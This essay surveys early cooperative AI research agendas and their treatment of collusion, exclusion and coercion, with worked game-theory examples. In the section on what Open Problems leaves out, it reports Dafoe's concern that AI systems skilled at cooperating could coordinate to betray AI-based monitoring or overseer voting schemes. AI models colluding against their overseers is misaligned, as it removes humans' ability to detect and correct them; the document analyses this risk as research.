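# How early research agendas on cooperative AI treated the downsides of cooperation

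## The founding documents and the ideas they share

Cooperative AI is a field of research on how AI systems, people and organisations can find ways to make one another better off, and how AI can help them do so. Examples range from self-driving cars that must merge in heavy traffic to governments that would all gain from sharing data on a disease outbreak. The field took its name and much of its vocabulary from a handful of documents published between 2019 and 2021.

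Three groups wrote the founding documents. A group at DeepMind and Oxford wanted AI research to produce more cooperation. A small nonprofit, called the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) since March 2020, wanted to prevent catastrophic conflict between powerful AI systems. Two academics, Andrew Critch and David Krueger, asked which kinds of AI research might help humanity avoid extinction. All three groups conceded that better cooperation, or the skills behind it, can do harm. For example, companies that cooperate on prices hurt their customers, and learning to make believable promises also teaches something about making believable threats. But the groups had different goals and saw the harm arising in different places.

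### The documents in order

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) was the earliest of the documents to be drafted, in August 2019, and among the last to be finished, with the current draft dated 15 December 2020. Allan Dafoe worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, part of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute; the other seven authors worked at DeepMind, one of them jointly with the University of Waterloo. They prepared the paper for a workshop at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and meant it to start a field. They complained that machine learning had spent too much effort on games such as chess, Go and two-player poker, where one side can only gain what the other loses, and supported this with a rough keyword count. In machine learning and reinforcement learning (training by reward) papers, 10–15% of multi-agent citations were to work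 on pure conflict, compared with 2% in economics papers and 4% in other multi-agent research.

Most of the paper deals with four abilities that make cooperation possible: understanding other agents, communicating with them, making commitments and building institutions. A short section near the end describes three downsides: cooperation itself can cause harm through exclusion and collusion, improving cooperative skills can also improve coercive ones, and cooperation depends on coercion and competition.

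Four months after that first draft, in December 2019, the Effective Altruism Foundation, a nonprofit that had just moved its headquarters from Berlin to London, began posting a research agenda online in instalments. The primary author was Jesse Clifton, a doctoral student in statistics who had joined the research team part-time. Several sections grew out of writings by Lukas Gloor, Daniel Kokotajlo, Caspar Oesterheld and Johannes Treutlein. The complete text, Clifton's *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (2020), is dated January 2020. "The CLR agenda" is a convenient name for it but an anachronistic one, because the organisation only announced its present name, the Center on Long-Term Risk (2020), on 6 March.

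Clifton's agenda is meant to prevent "cooperation failures" among actors who have transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Clifton uses "cooperation failures" for potentially catastrophic inefficiencies: destructive conflict, coercion, and social dilemmas that destroy value over long periods. In the preface, the Center on Long-Term Risk said it was motivated by the risk of suffering on a cosmic scale, but it expected the agenda's questions to interest people with other values too.

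The third document, from Berkeley and Montréal, was *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, in which Critch and Krueger (2020) considered how each of twenty-nine directions of AI research might help humanity survive. The Center for Human-Compatible AI, where Critch worked, announced the report on 30 May 2020 (CHAI, 2020), though its cover is dated 11 June. Critch and Krueger sorted the directions by the number of people and AI systems involved, from one person with one system to many people with many systems. Cooperation problems multiply as those numbers grow. They also discussed the possible bad side effects of every direction, explaining that including only harmless research would have left them with "a very empty document".

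Critch (2020) followed this with a more opinionated piece, *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, on 19 November 2020. It gave ten existing research areas scores out of 10, which Critch called entirely subjective. Multi-agent reinforcement learning, which covers much of the technical work on cooperation between machines, scored 2 for its helpfulness to existential safety. Interpretability and accountability scored 8. Critch warned that even the most promising multi-agent work might make it easier for machines to cooperate or collude "at the exclusion of humans".

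*Open Problems* was finished less than a month later, but its concern with downsides was not a late addition prompted by Critch. The organisers of the NeurIPS workshop had already called for research on "exclusion, collusion, and coercion" in a statement published on 1 September.

The last two founding documents are shorter. In March 2021 the Center on Long-Term Risk published an update on its work with multi-agent systems, describing its method as intervening in the design of powerful AI to make it more cooperative. On 4 May 2021 *Nature* published a comment, "Cooperative AI: machines must learn to find common ground". Dafoe, Yoram Bachrach, Kate Larson and Thore Graepel, who had all worked on *Open Problems*, wrote it with Gillian Hadfield, a scholar of government and policy, and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft. In a passage reprinted by the University of Waterloo, they called for research on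 cooperative games, on norms, and on social tools that promote cooperation. Rohin Shah, a DeepMind researcher, summarized the comment in the Alignment Newsletter as saying that researchers should build systems that promote "mutually beneficial joint action" rather than autonomous systems that act in a world without other agents.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma and the terms that go with it

*Open Problems* and the CLR agenda both include the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the traditional story, the police question two suspects separately, and each can stay silent (cooperate) or inform on the other (defect). Clifton's payoffs fit this story if one reads them as years in prison with a minus sign. Player 1's payoff comes first in each cell.

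| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
| **Player 1 defects** | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

If Player 2 cooperates, Player 1 gets 0 by defecting and −1 by cooperating. If Player 2 defects, Player 1 gets −2 by defecting and −3 by cooperating. Defecting is better by one point either way, and the same is true for Player 2, so both defect and get −2 each. This is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices from which neither player can gain by changing only their own choice. Yet both would have done better by cooperating, which would have given them −1 each. Clifton notes that one of the most prominent applications is the arms race, in which two states both build up weapons because neither wants to disarm alone, though both would prefer that neither did.

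Clifton, following the sociologists Macy and Flache, splits the temptation to defect into two parts. *Greed* is what a player gains by exploiting a cooperator, here 0 − (−1) = 1. *Fear* is what a player loses by cooperating with a defector instead of defecting too, here −2 − (−3) = 1. A game with only one of them can still be a social dilemma. The Prisoner's Dilemma has both, which is part of why it is so hard to resolve.

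A *Pareto improvement* is a change that makes at least one party better off and none worse off. Moving from −2 each to −1 each is a Pareto improvement, but moving from mutual defection to the top right cell is not, because Player 1 loses one point while Player 2 gains two. Dafoe and colleagues base their account of cooperation on this idea. In a footnote, they describe cooperation as a set of actions that leaves the players better off, in the Pareto sense, than another set they could have taken. Under this definition, players can't cooperate if no worse outcome was possible.

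The players' interests in this game partly agree (both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection) and partly conflict (each would most like to be the lone defector). Such interactions have *mixed motives*. They fill the wide middle ground between pure common interest, where whatever helps one player helps the others, and pure conflict, where one player's gain always goes with another's loss. Dafoe and colleagues point to a catalogue of two-player games with two choices each, which has 144 distinct games if one looks only at how the players rank the outcomes. The overwhelming majority of these games contain some common interest.

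The Prisoner's Dilemma is an easy case in one respect, because only one outcome counts as cooperative. Most real problems have several cooperative outcomes, as the Center on Long-Term Risk stressed in its 2021 update, and the parties disagree about which to choose. Two companies may both want a joint venture but disagree about how to divide the shares.

The last basic term is *credible commitment*. By credibility, Clifton means whether one agent has reason to believe that another will do what it says. The Prisoner's Dilemma shows why this matters and why not every promise works. Suppose Player 1 promises to cooperate no matter what, and can somehow make the promise binding. This removes Player 2's fear but not its greed, so Player 2 defects, collects 0, and leaves Player 1 with −3. A *conditional* commitment works better. If Player 1 binds itself to cooperate if and only if Player 2 does,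 Player 2 can only choose between −1 each and −2 each, so it cooperates.

That assumes Player 2 believes the commitment. Let *q* be the probability Player 2 assigns to the commitment being real, and suppose that Player 1 would defect if not bound by it. Defecting then gives Player 2 −2 for certain, while cooperating gives −1 with probability *q* and −3 otherwise, an average of −3 + 2*q*. Cooperating has the higher average payoff only if *q* is above one half. With these payoffs, even a sincere promise achieves nothing if Player 2 thinks it more likely false than true. Both groups were therefore interested in what might help agents prove their intentions, including contracts, reputations and software that other agents can inspect, although the same proof would also make threats credible.

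### Whose welfare counts

*Open Problems* defines cooperation as agents finding ways to improve their *joint* welfare. It says that advances in cooperative competence should "by definition" improve the welfare of the cooperating agents, but it leaves open how they affect anyone else.

Two players can cooperate successfully even when their cooperation harms someone else. Suppose the game above also has a bystander, who has no move but may lose points when the players cooperate. The players gain one point each by moving from mutual defection to mutual cooperation. If the bystander loses nothing, the change is a Pareto improvement for all three. If the bystander loses one point, it is no longer a Pareto improvement, though the players gain enough to compensate the bystander. (Economists call this weaker standard Kaldor-Hicks efficiency, and Dafoe and colleagues mention it among the looser definitions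 of a cooperative outcome.) If the bystander loses five points, the three together are three points worse off, although the two players have cooperated just as successfully as in the other cases.

Dafoe and colleagues wanted a precise problem because they feared that "Cooperative AI" would blur into neighbouring labels such as "beneficial AI" and come to mean anything good. Improving the joint welfare of a given set of agents in a given situation is fairly precise, but somebody has to choose the set of agents first. Dafoe and colleagues also describe a "planner perspective", which considers the welfare of a whole interacting population. A planner could count the bystander, but that too depends on whom the planner includes in the population. They were well aware that this choice can matter. When they explain why pure conflict is so rare, they observe that a third player will usually give some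 pair a chance to cooperate, "if only against the third player".

Clifton's definition of cooperation failure has the same gap. A cooperation failure is an inefficiency among the actors in an interaction, and the agenda's games include payoffs only for the players. Two AI-run firms that smoothly divide a market between them at their customers' expense have not failed to cooperate in this sense. The agenda does mention outsiders, for instance where Clifton suggests that case studies of extortion should record damage to third parties, but the definition does not require taking them into account.

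### Shared people and shared money

Meetings, reading lists and funding connected the work that was hopeful about cooperation with the work that feared conflict, so the record doesn't support treating them as rival schools. In May 2019, three months before the first draft of *Open Problems*, the group that became the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) ran a workshop near San Francisco for 21 researchers. According to CLR's *Our plans for 2020*, they came from leading institutes and laboratories including DeepMind and the Future of Humanity Institute, the two main affiliations of the researchers who wrote *Open Problems*. Clifton acknowledges that his agenda overlaps with Dafoe's earlier agenda on AI governance in its interest in strategy. Its reading list includes papers by Joel Leibo and Edward Hughes, who both later co-wrote *Open Problems*, and one that Graepel wrote with Tobias Baumann, who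 helped develop one of CLR's main proposals for defusing threats.

The acknowledgements and citations show similar links. Clifton thanks Krueger and Shah for comments. Dafoe and colleagues thank Critch and Shah, and cite ARCHES as an agenda partly about cooperation. In its 2021 update, CLR recommends both *Open Problems* and ARCHES as work whose motives differ from CLR's own.

The *Nature* comment also announced a new charity, the Cooperative AI Foundation, to support research on the "cooperative intelligence" of advanced AI. The Center on Emerging Risk Research, a Swiss nonprofit, committed $15 million to it. The center has since renamed itself Macroscopic Ventures, according to the EA Forum's entry *Cooperative AI Foundation*. The first list of prospective trustees included Dafoe, Hadfield, Horvitz, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, and Ruairi Donnelly, whom CLR had thanked for feedback on its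 plans for 2020.

Clifton, who is also a grantmaking officer for Macroscopic Ventures, was not on that list but later joined the board, where Dafoe and Graepel are also trustees. Hughes, Leibo and Larson are advisers, so five of the eight people who wrote *Open Problems* have a role at the Cooperative AI Foundation. The foundation's mission statement agrees with CLR that the ability to honour agreements could also serve coercive threats, but because of these ties, the agreement is weak evidence that two groups reached the same conclusion independently.

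The camps differed in emphasis, but this affected what each worked on. Dafoe and colleagues began with the gains that agents miss when they fail to cooperate, and discussed the dangers near the end. Clifton began with wars and threats that are carried out, and treated cooperation mostly as the way to avoid them.

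## How "Open Problems in Cooperative AI" described collusion, exclusion and coercion

*Open Problems* devotes about three of its thirty-one pages of main text to the downsides of cooperation and about sixteen to the four cooperative abilities. Dafoe and colleagues discuss three categories of downside in order: harm to outsiders, skills that are also useful for coercion, and cooperation's dependence on coercion and competition. The discussion argues by example, mostly from human society, and contains no experiments or models.

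### Harm to people outside the group

The first examples of exclusion in *Open Problems* are cryptocurrencies, hidden websites and their reputation systems, which help criminals cooperate. Dafoe and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Wojtek Przepiorka, Lukas Norbutas and Rense Corten of an online market for illegal drugs. According to a summary by NSCR, a Dutch institute for research on crime, sellers with good ratings charged more and sold faster than those with poor ratings or none. The traders were anonymous and had no recourse to a court, but the ratings gave them a reason to deal honestly. Shortly before its section on downsides, *Open Problems* recommends more research on the same mechanism, with eBay and Amazon among its examples.

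Another example is rent seeking, where people work together to move value from the rest of society to themselves instead of producing more. A typical case is an industry lobbying for a tariff on its foreign competitors. Dafoe and colleagues also mention international politics, where greater cohesion within one country can endanger its rivals. This example fits least well, since the rivals suffer only if the country uses its cohesion against them.

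"Open Problems in Cooperative AI" describes collusion as cooperation that undermines a useful kind of competition. Competition can make people work harder, reveal private information and direct resources to where they are worth most. Students who share answers in an exam all get better marks, but nobody can tell from the marks who knows the subject any more. A peer reviewer who takes money from an author makes both of them better off but harms the journal's readers, who trust a bad paper. The paper's other examples include firms that agree on prices and policymakers who take bribes. Dafoe and colleagues also cite work in economics and law suggesting that pricing software may make collusion more likely even if the firms never communicate.

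The paper doesn't clearly separate exclusion from collusion. Its paragraph on exclusion mentions bidders who rig an auction, and its paragraph on collusion mentions firms that fix prices. In both cases, people outside the group lose because its members stopped competing with each other.

### Two sellers who stop competing

A small market shows how large the loss to outsiders can be. Two sellers offer the same product, which costs each of them 20 per unit to make. At a price of *P*, buyers want 100 − *P* units in total, and they always buy from the cheaper seller.

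If the sellers compete on price, each has a reason to undercut the other as long as the price is above 20, so the price falls to 20 and neither makes a profit. Buyers take 80 units. Some would have paid nearly 100 and others barely more than 20. The buyers' surplus is the difference between what they would have paid and what they pay, added up over all 80 units, which is ½ × 80 × 80 = 3,200.

If the sellers collude, they pick the price that maximizes their joint profit, (*P* − 20) × (100 − *P*). That price is 60, halfway between 20 and 100. They sell 40 units at a profit of 40 each.

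| | Price | Units sold | Sellers' joint profit | Buyers' surplus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Competition** | 20 | 80 | 0 | 3,200 | 3,200 |
| **Collusion** | 60 | 40 | 1,600 | 800 | 2,400 |

The buyers lose 2,400, of which 1,600 goes to the cooperating pair of sellers. The other 800 is lost to everyone because buyers no longer get 40 units that were each worth more to them than they would have cost to make. The cooperation is a complete success for the sellers, since no other price would earn them more in total, but a planner who also counts the buyers' interests would want it to fail.

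An agreement to charge 60 may well fail by itself. At that price each seller earns 800. A seller who quietly drops its price to 59 takes the whole market and earns 39 × 41 = 1,599, while the other earns nothing. Each seller would therefore like to cheat, whatever it has promised, and if both keep undercutting, the price falls back to 20. The sellers face much the same problem as the suspects in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and the techniques that help players cooperate in that dilemma, such as binding conditional promises, would also help the sellers collude.

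Here the public is better off if the players in the prisoner's dilemma don't cooperate. This is also true in the traditional story, at least if the suspects are guilty. The police question them separately to stop them from cooperating.

Dafoe and colleagues hypothesize that large and widely shared increases in cooperative ability usually do more good than harm, but they leave open when a particular increase does. The example of the two sellers doesn't refute this hypothesis, because it shows only that successful cooperation can lower the total, as the bystander example did in the previous section.

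### Skills that also serve threats and deception

Collusion and exclusion are harms that come from successful cooperation, while coercion comes from what agents learn as they become able to cooperate. Dafoe and colleagues define coercion as an attempt to get something from another party through threats or force. They consider it worse than harmful cooperation in one respect, because cooperation at least benefits those who take part, while coercion may not.

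In a February 2025 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Dafoe stressed that the field is about skill rather than kindness. He said that people who send an AI system to bargain for them will want it to represent their interests faithfully, not to be nice. He called cooperative skill a dual-use capability, meaning that it can serve good or bad ends. *Open Problems* makes this case in a sentence or two for each of its four abilities.

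*Understanding* another agent means knowing what it wants, believes and can do. This knowledge helps a partner find a deal that suits both sides, but it also helps someone planning to coerce the agent find its weak points. Dafoe and colleagues remark in a footnote that Machiavelli and Sun Tzu both advised learning an adversary's capabilities and intentions while hiding one's own.

*Communication* gets harder when interests conflict, because each side has a reason to lie. To cooperate under these conditions, an agent must learn to send messages that others believe are honest and to tell when others are lying. Both skills also help a deceiver, who needs to seem honest and can lie better by knowing how people spot lies. Training that rewards an agent for being believed doesn't by itself teach it to tell the truth. Dafoe and colleagues give deception as their example of a coercive ability, but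 this stretches their own definition, since a lie can succeed without threats or force.

*Commitment* makes both promises and threats believable. The game of Chicken, an example from earlier in the paper, shows how similar the two can be. Two drivers head towards each other, and each must swerve or go straight. They get 1 point each if both swerve and 0 each if both go straight. If only one swerves, that driver gets 0.5 and the other gets 1.5. Dafoe and colleagues point out that a driver who can credibly commit to going straight averts disaster, because the other driver will then do best by swerving.

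This is true, but the commitment works only because it threatens a crash. Whether it counts as cooperation or coercion depends on what would have happened without it. If the drivers would have crashed, both gain from the commitment, and it looks like cooperation. If both would have swerved, the committed driver has used a threat to take half a point from the other, which is coercion by the paper's definition.

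"Open Problems in Cooperative AI" warns that insights into designing *institutions* for cooperation may also help people promote obedience or make institutions serve a few. Voting is one example. In their survey of the field, Dafoe and colleagues cite research on how hard it is to manipulate an election under various voting rules. This research helps designers choose a rule that resists manipulation, but it also shows manipulators which rules are vulnerable.

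The four abilities can reinforce each other in a single act of extortion. Suppose an extortionist threatens to do 100 points of damage unless the victim pays. Let *q* be the victim's estimate of the probability that the damage will follow a refusal, and *r* their estimate of the probability that it will follow even if they pay. The victim expects to lose 100*q* by refusing and *d* + 100*r* by paying a demand of *d*, so they are better off paying only if *d* is less than 100 × (*q* − *r*).

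The extortionist can get at most 20 when *q* is 0.5 and *r* is 0.3, but up to 80 when *q* is 0.9 and *r* is 0.1. Understanding helps the extortionist judge how much the damage would hurt the victim, so that it doesn't demand too much and get nothing. Communication lets it make the demand. Commitment can raise *q* and lower *r*. An institution, such as a public record of how the extortionist treated earlier victims, can also lower *r*.

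Lowering *r* means making a credible promise to leave the victim alone after payment. Extortion requires both a credible threat and a credible promise. This makes the overlap somewhat worse than the paper suggests, because even a technique that worked only for promises would help an extortionist somewhat.

### Coercion and rivalry that hold cooperation together

The third category is coercion. Keeping coercive abilities out of AI systems could backfire because, as Dafoe and colleagues note, punishment is often critical for sustaining cooperation. Their main example is the legal contract, in which each party agrees to accept punishment if it breaks its word.

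The Prisoner's Dilemma from the previous section shows how this works. Mutual cooperation gave −1 each and mutual defection −2 each, and defecting was always better by one point. If both players sign a contract under which a court fines anyone who defects 1.5 points, defecting against a cooperator gives 0 − 1.5 = −1.5, which is worse than the −1 from cooperating. Defecting against a defector gives −2 − 1.5 = −3.5, which is worse than the −3 from cooperating. Both players therefore cooperate and the court never collects a fine, but without its power to fine them, they would go back to defecting.

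A court that can fine players 1.5 points for defecting can also extort them by threatening to take those points for any other reason, and players would give up to 1.5 points to avoid that. If it demands 0.5 from each, they end up with −1.5, which is still better than having no court. If it demands 1.4, they end up with −2.4, which is worse than the mutual defection the court was meant to prevent. Whether an enforcer helps the players therefore depends on what limits its demands.

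Dafoe and colleagues give two examples of coercive power that many people approve of. Parents should be able to stop a small child from running into the road, and people often regard a monopoly on violence as a requirement for a working state. In both cases, the approval depends on who has the power, and Dafoe and colleagues specify *responsible* parents in the first example. They conclude that coercive ability isn't always harmful, just as cooperative ability isn't always beneficial.

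Punishment sustains harmful cooperation as well. Suppose the two sellers meet in the market repeatedly, with a probability *p* of another round after each one. Each threatens to return permanently to a price of 20 if the other undercuts. Keeping to the agreement earns a seller 800 per round, or 800 ÷ (1 − *p*) on average over the whole relationship. Cheating earns about 1,600 once and nothing afterwards. The agreement therefore holds if *p* is at least about one half, because the threat of a price war then deters cheating, as the court does for the two players.

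The paper's other reason why coercion and cooperation are hard to separate is that agents can learn to cooperate by competing. Dafoe and colleagues argue that competition between groups has been one of the greatest drivers of cooperative ability. They think it plausible that it drove the major transitions in biological and cultural evolution, such as those from single cells to multicellular organisms and from tribes to cities. Competition also helps machines learn, since opponents that improve together keep giving each other harder problems. Elsewhere they mention AI systems that learn teamwork in order to win games such as Capture the Flag, where two teams have opposite interests but the members of each team share a goal.

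If competition between teams is the best way to teach cooperation, agents will also learn to fight. This argument is in tension with the paper's complaint that AI research pays too much attention to games of pure conflict, because a contest between two teams is such a game if each team is treated as a single player. Dafoe and colleagues don't resolve the tension. They say only that it may be hard to train cooperative skill without also training coercion and competition, and ask whether researchers could improve the first without the others. Their evidence is also uneven. They cite experiments for the well-studied finding that punishment supports cooperation, but call the role of group competition in evolution "plausible".

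### How the wording changed

The NeurIPS workshop statement that named exclusion, collusion and coercion was published in September 2020, but the organisers had been circulating it to possible co-organisers since 4 June. The version on the Cooperative AI Foundation's website also calls for research on how to channel cooperative skills so that they do people the most good.

The workshop also accepted a more practical paper on collusion, in which Gabriele Farina and three coauthors offered faster algorithms for finding the best collusive strategies in zero-sum games.

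In December, the abstract of *Open Problems* repeated the sentence from the workshop statement almost word for word but dropped collusion, naming only exclusion and coercion. In the body of the paper, collusion shares a heading with exclusion. An extended abstract by Dafoe and colleagues, on the website of the Centre for the Governance of AI, keeps a paragraph on downsides but also omits the word "collusion". They probably cut the word to tidy the text, since they treat collusion as one way in which cooperation harms outsiders, but anyone who read only the abstract would not have seen collusion mentioned.

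The two public summaries of the May 2021 *Nature* comment don't show whether it kept the warning, since a short summary can easily leave out a caveat. Rohin Shah, in the *Alignment Newsletter*, describes the comment's three kinds of cooperation (between AI systems, between AI systems and people, and among people with the help of AI) and reports no downsides. He agrees that progress on all three would probably make the world better, but links to some arguments against. The University of Waterloo's news item mentions the opposite danger, that AI systems that deal badly with people may disrupt personal and social relationships "in disastrous ways".

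### What the discussion leaves out

*Open Problems* gives examples of exclusion and collusion in which the cooperating parties are people, firms or countries. The only example that involves AI is pricing software, which does what its owners want at the customers' expense. The paper never considers that AI systems might collude against the people who oversee them.

The omission of collusion against overseers follows from how Dafoe and colleagues defined the field. They distinguish "vertical" problems, where a person wants a machine to do as intended, from "horizontal" ones, where several parties have interests that all deserve to count. They assign vertical problems to research on AI alignment, while cooperative AI takes the agents' goals as given and deals mainly with horizontal problems. Collusion against overseers doesn't fit either category, because the machines cooperate horizontally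 and this breaks down vertical control.

"Open Problems in Cooperative AI" lists ways in which cooperation between machines is different, including faster communication and languages that emerge between machines and are hard for people to interpret. It also warns that machines may find solutions, good and bad, that human groups would not. The section on downsides doesn't return to these points, although Critch had warned only weeks earlier that machines might cooperate to the exclusion of humans.

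Dafoe filled this gap in the 80,000 Hours interview. He explained that many plans for keeping advanced AI safe use some AI systems to watch others, or have several overseers vote. These plans assume that systems with different training will find it hard to coordinate a betrayal, and that assumption may fail if the systems are good at cooperating. Dafoe said this was probably one of the biggest downsides of cooperative AI research for safety.

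Dafoe also accepted that people in general could be excluded. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, had brought up factory farming, where human cooperation has gone very badly for animals that can't take part in any agreement. Dafoe called it a possible cautionary tale for humans. AI systems that cooperate much better with each other than with people might leave people out of trade and decision-making.

Collusion became a prominent term in the field again in the same month, when *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, named it as one of three ways that systems of many AI agents can fail, along with miscoordination and conflict. Exclusion, which *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* put first in 2020, is not on the list.

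## The argument that widely shared cooperative ability does more good than harm

Dafoe and colleagues knew that cooperation can do harm, but they still expected it to do more good. They stated this as a conjecture, the "Hypothesis that Broad Cooperative Competence is Beneficial", which holds that "large and broadly distributed increases in cooperative competence" tend, on net, to be "broadly welfare improving". They called this a baseline and supported it with two theoretical arguments and one from history.

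The qualifiers matter. "Tend" and "on net" allow for exceptions and for losers. "Broadly distributed" rules out cases where one firm or army gets better at cooperating and nobody else does. Dafoe and colleagues don't explain "large", but there is a good reason for it. Two sellers can agree on a price far more easily than thousands of buyers can organise against them, so a small increase in everyone's skill might help only the sellers. (The economist Mancur Olson, whom they cite on rent seeking, argued that small groups generally organise more easily than large ones.)

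"Broadly welfare improving" is ambiguous. It could mean that most people gain, or only that total welfare usually rises.

In the 80,000 Hours interview four years later, Dafoe said the hypothesis was probably true and compared it to the case for trade. Two countries that start trading may shut out a former supplier. But every country keeps looking for its best role in the world economy, and eventually almost everyone gains, though the supplier may have to wait a long time.

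### Direct gains and harm to outsiders

By definition, cooperation makes the cooperators better off. Dafoe and colleagues call this its first-order effect and count harm to outsiders as a second-order effect. They find it plausible that when cooperative skill spreads widely, the direct gains will often outweigh the harms. They say this depends on the social context and leave the details open.

"Second-order" describes how a harm arises, though, not its size. When the two sellers in the previous section colluded, they gained 1,600 and their customers lost 2,400. The argument therefore depends on everyone getting better at cooperating, so that the customers can organise too.

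Suppose all the buyers join a purchasing club, which negotiates with the two sellers. As before, each unit costs 20 to make, and buyers want 100 − *P* units at a price of *P*. If the two sides bargain efficiently, they choose the quantity that maximizes their joint surplus and then negotiate how to divide it. That quantity is 80 units, because each of those units is worth at least 20 to some buyer. The club could pay the sellers a fixed fee and then buy as much as its members want at 20 per unit. Total surplus returns to its competitive level of 3,200.

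The size of the fee depends on what happens if the talks fail. If the sellers would go back to charging everyone 60, they would get 1,600 and the buyers 800. A deal adds 800, and splitting that equally gives the sellers 2,000 and the buyers 1,200. If there would be no trade at all, neither side would get anything without a deal, so an equal split gives them 1,600 each.

| | Units sold | Sellers | Buyers | Total |
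|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Competition** | 80 | 0 | 3,200 | 3,200 |
| **Only the sellers organise** | 40 | 1,600 | 800 | 2,400 |
| **Both organise; sellers would otherwise charge 60** | 80 | 2,000 | 1,200 | 3,200 |
| **Both organise; otherwise no trade** | 80 | 1,600 | 1,600 | 3,200 |

Organising helps the buyers, but they still get at most half of what competition gave them. If the sellers can fall back on a price of 60, they will never accept less than 1,600, which leaves the buyers at most 1,600 however well they negotiate. Compared with the competitive market, everyone has become better at cooperating, but the total gain is unchanged and between 1,600 and 2,000 of it has moved from buyers to sellers. This is a hard case for the hypothesis because the competitive market already produced every possible gain. Cooperation has more to offer on problems such as preparing for a pandemic, where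 many possible gains have yet to be made.

The result also depends on the fixed fee. Suppose the club and the sellers can negotiate only a price per unit, and failure means no trade. A standard model of bargaining, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains, then gives a price of 40. Buyers take 60 units and get 1,800, the sellers get 1,200, and the total is 3,000. The buyers get more than under the efficient deal, although the total is smaller. If the sellers can fall back on a price of 60, the talks achieve nothing, because no other price per unit earns the sellers as much.

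Economists have often assumed the problem away. They have mostly studied efficient contracts with lump-sum payments, as Collard-Wexler notes in a *Discussion of "Welfare Effects of Buyer and Seller Power"*. *Welfare Effects of Buyer and Seller Power* (Demirer and Rubens, 2025) drops this assumption. In their model, a buyer and a seller bargain over a price per unit, and the seller's costs rise with output. The two sides' market power exactly offset each other at a single level of buyer power, on a scale from 0 to 1. Output falls if the buyer has more or less power than that.

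That level varies a lot between markets. For employers of American construction workers it would be 0.42 if the workers unionised, so output would be highest with slightly more power on the union's side. For buyers of Chinese tobacco it would be 0.92, so a farmers' cooperative would probably reduce output by taking too much power away from the buyers. These estimates leave out longer-run effects such as changes in investment.

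*Multilateral Market Power in Input-Output Networks*, a 2026 paper that models whole supply chains, is even less encouraging. In its model, giving buyers market power alongside sellers worsens the distortions and makes the market less efficient. In a chain of identical firms, it also equalises profits, whereas firms nearer the start of the chain earn more if only sellers have power. The purchasing club, by contrast, restored the total without restoring the old division.

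Private information is another obstacle. Loertscher and Marx, in a comment on proposed merger guidelines, cite a 1983 theorem by Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite about one buyer and one seller who each know only their own valuation of a good. If the ranges of possible valuations overlap, no voluntary procedure can guarantee that they trade whenever the buyer values the good more than the seller does, unless somebody subsidises it.

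Better cooperators might get around this. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Dafoe imagined two AI delegates bargaining inside a sealed box that releases only the final deal or reports that there is none. This would protect both sides' secrets, but the delegates could still bluff inside the box, so the theorem would still apply unless they could verify each other's claims. Dafoe also suggested that the parties might prove their goals and alternatives to a trusted mediator, which would provide the needed verification.

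Experiments with language models also suggest that efficiency and distribution are separate matters. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), AI buyers and sellers bargained in a simulated supply chain with private information. They reached highly efficient deals whether the stakes were low or high, but the buyers' share of the surplus rose from 39.9% to 52.7% when the retail price doubled from 60 to 120. The most capable model, GPT-5.2, split the surplus more evenly when it acted as the buyer, leaving more for the seller, which might disappoint a user who wanted the lowest price.

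Other experiments bear on whether cooperative ability will be "broadly distributed". In Project Deal, a week-long experiment in December 2025, 69 Anthropic employees let AI agents buy and sell their belongings. Stronger models got better prices, and people with weaker agents didn't notice that they were losing out, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals*. In the simulated consumer markets of *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), buyers with weaker agents paid roughly 2% more than buyers whose agents were as strong as the sellers'. That small difference adds up if most purchases work this way. Giving everyone an agent is not enough to spread bargaining ability evenly, and people who don't notice their losses have no reason to ask for a better agent.

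### Coercive gains that cancel

Even if research on cooperation unavoidably makes everyone better at coercion too, Dafoe and colleagues expect the coercive gains to mostly cancel out, just as the balance between two chess players hardly changes when both train hard. Cooperative gains, by contrast, add up or even multiply.

The benefits of cooperative skill can multiply when both parties improve. Suppose a deal succeeds only if both parties handle it well, and each does so half the time. A quarter of their deals then succeed. If one party improves to 80%, the success rate rises by 15 percentage points to 40%. If both improve, it rises by 39 points to 64%. Each party therefore has a reason to help the other improve, and Dafoe and colleagues make the same point about cooperative skill in general. This gives some hope that the skill will spread by itself. But sellers who fix prices have the same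 reason to train one another, and they may not want their customers to learn how to organise.

Even when gains in coercive ability cancel out, achieving them uses up resources. The chess players train for many hours and end up where they started relative to each other. They may enjoy the training, but two states that double their armies to keep the balance between them spend the money without any such benefit.

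Dafoe and colleagues say their argument works best for coercion that only transfers wealth. If two neighbours each steal 10 from the other, neither is worse off. If each burns down the other's barn, worth 10, they lose 20 between them. Gains in destructive ability can cancel out only if the neighbours rarely use it, so Dafoe and colleagues appeal to deterrence. They point out that nuclear weapons have not brought more destruction, because leaders who had them became much more careful about attacking each other.

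The main objection comes from the literature on near misses. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles, and Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged it a false alarm. The political scientist Scott Sagan, in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), collected many less famous accidents and false warnings in the American nuclear forces, including several from the Cuban Missile Crisis. One would expect no nuclear war if deterrence is safe, but people could also quite plausibly have avoided one by luck if deterrence is dangerous. Even with a 1% risk of nuclear war every year, the chance of getting from 1945 to 2020 without one would have been about 47%.

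Dafoe has since made a similar point, saying in the 80,000 Hours interview that nuclear brinkmanship had arguably done more expected harm to humanity than the world wars. His claim does not require extreme assumptions. If a full nuclear war would have killed a billion people and the Cold War carried a one in ten chance of it, the expected toll is 100 million, about as many as died in the two world wars combined.

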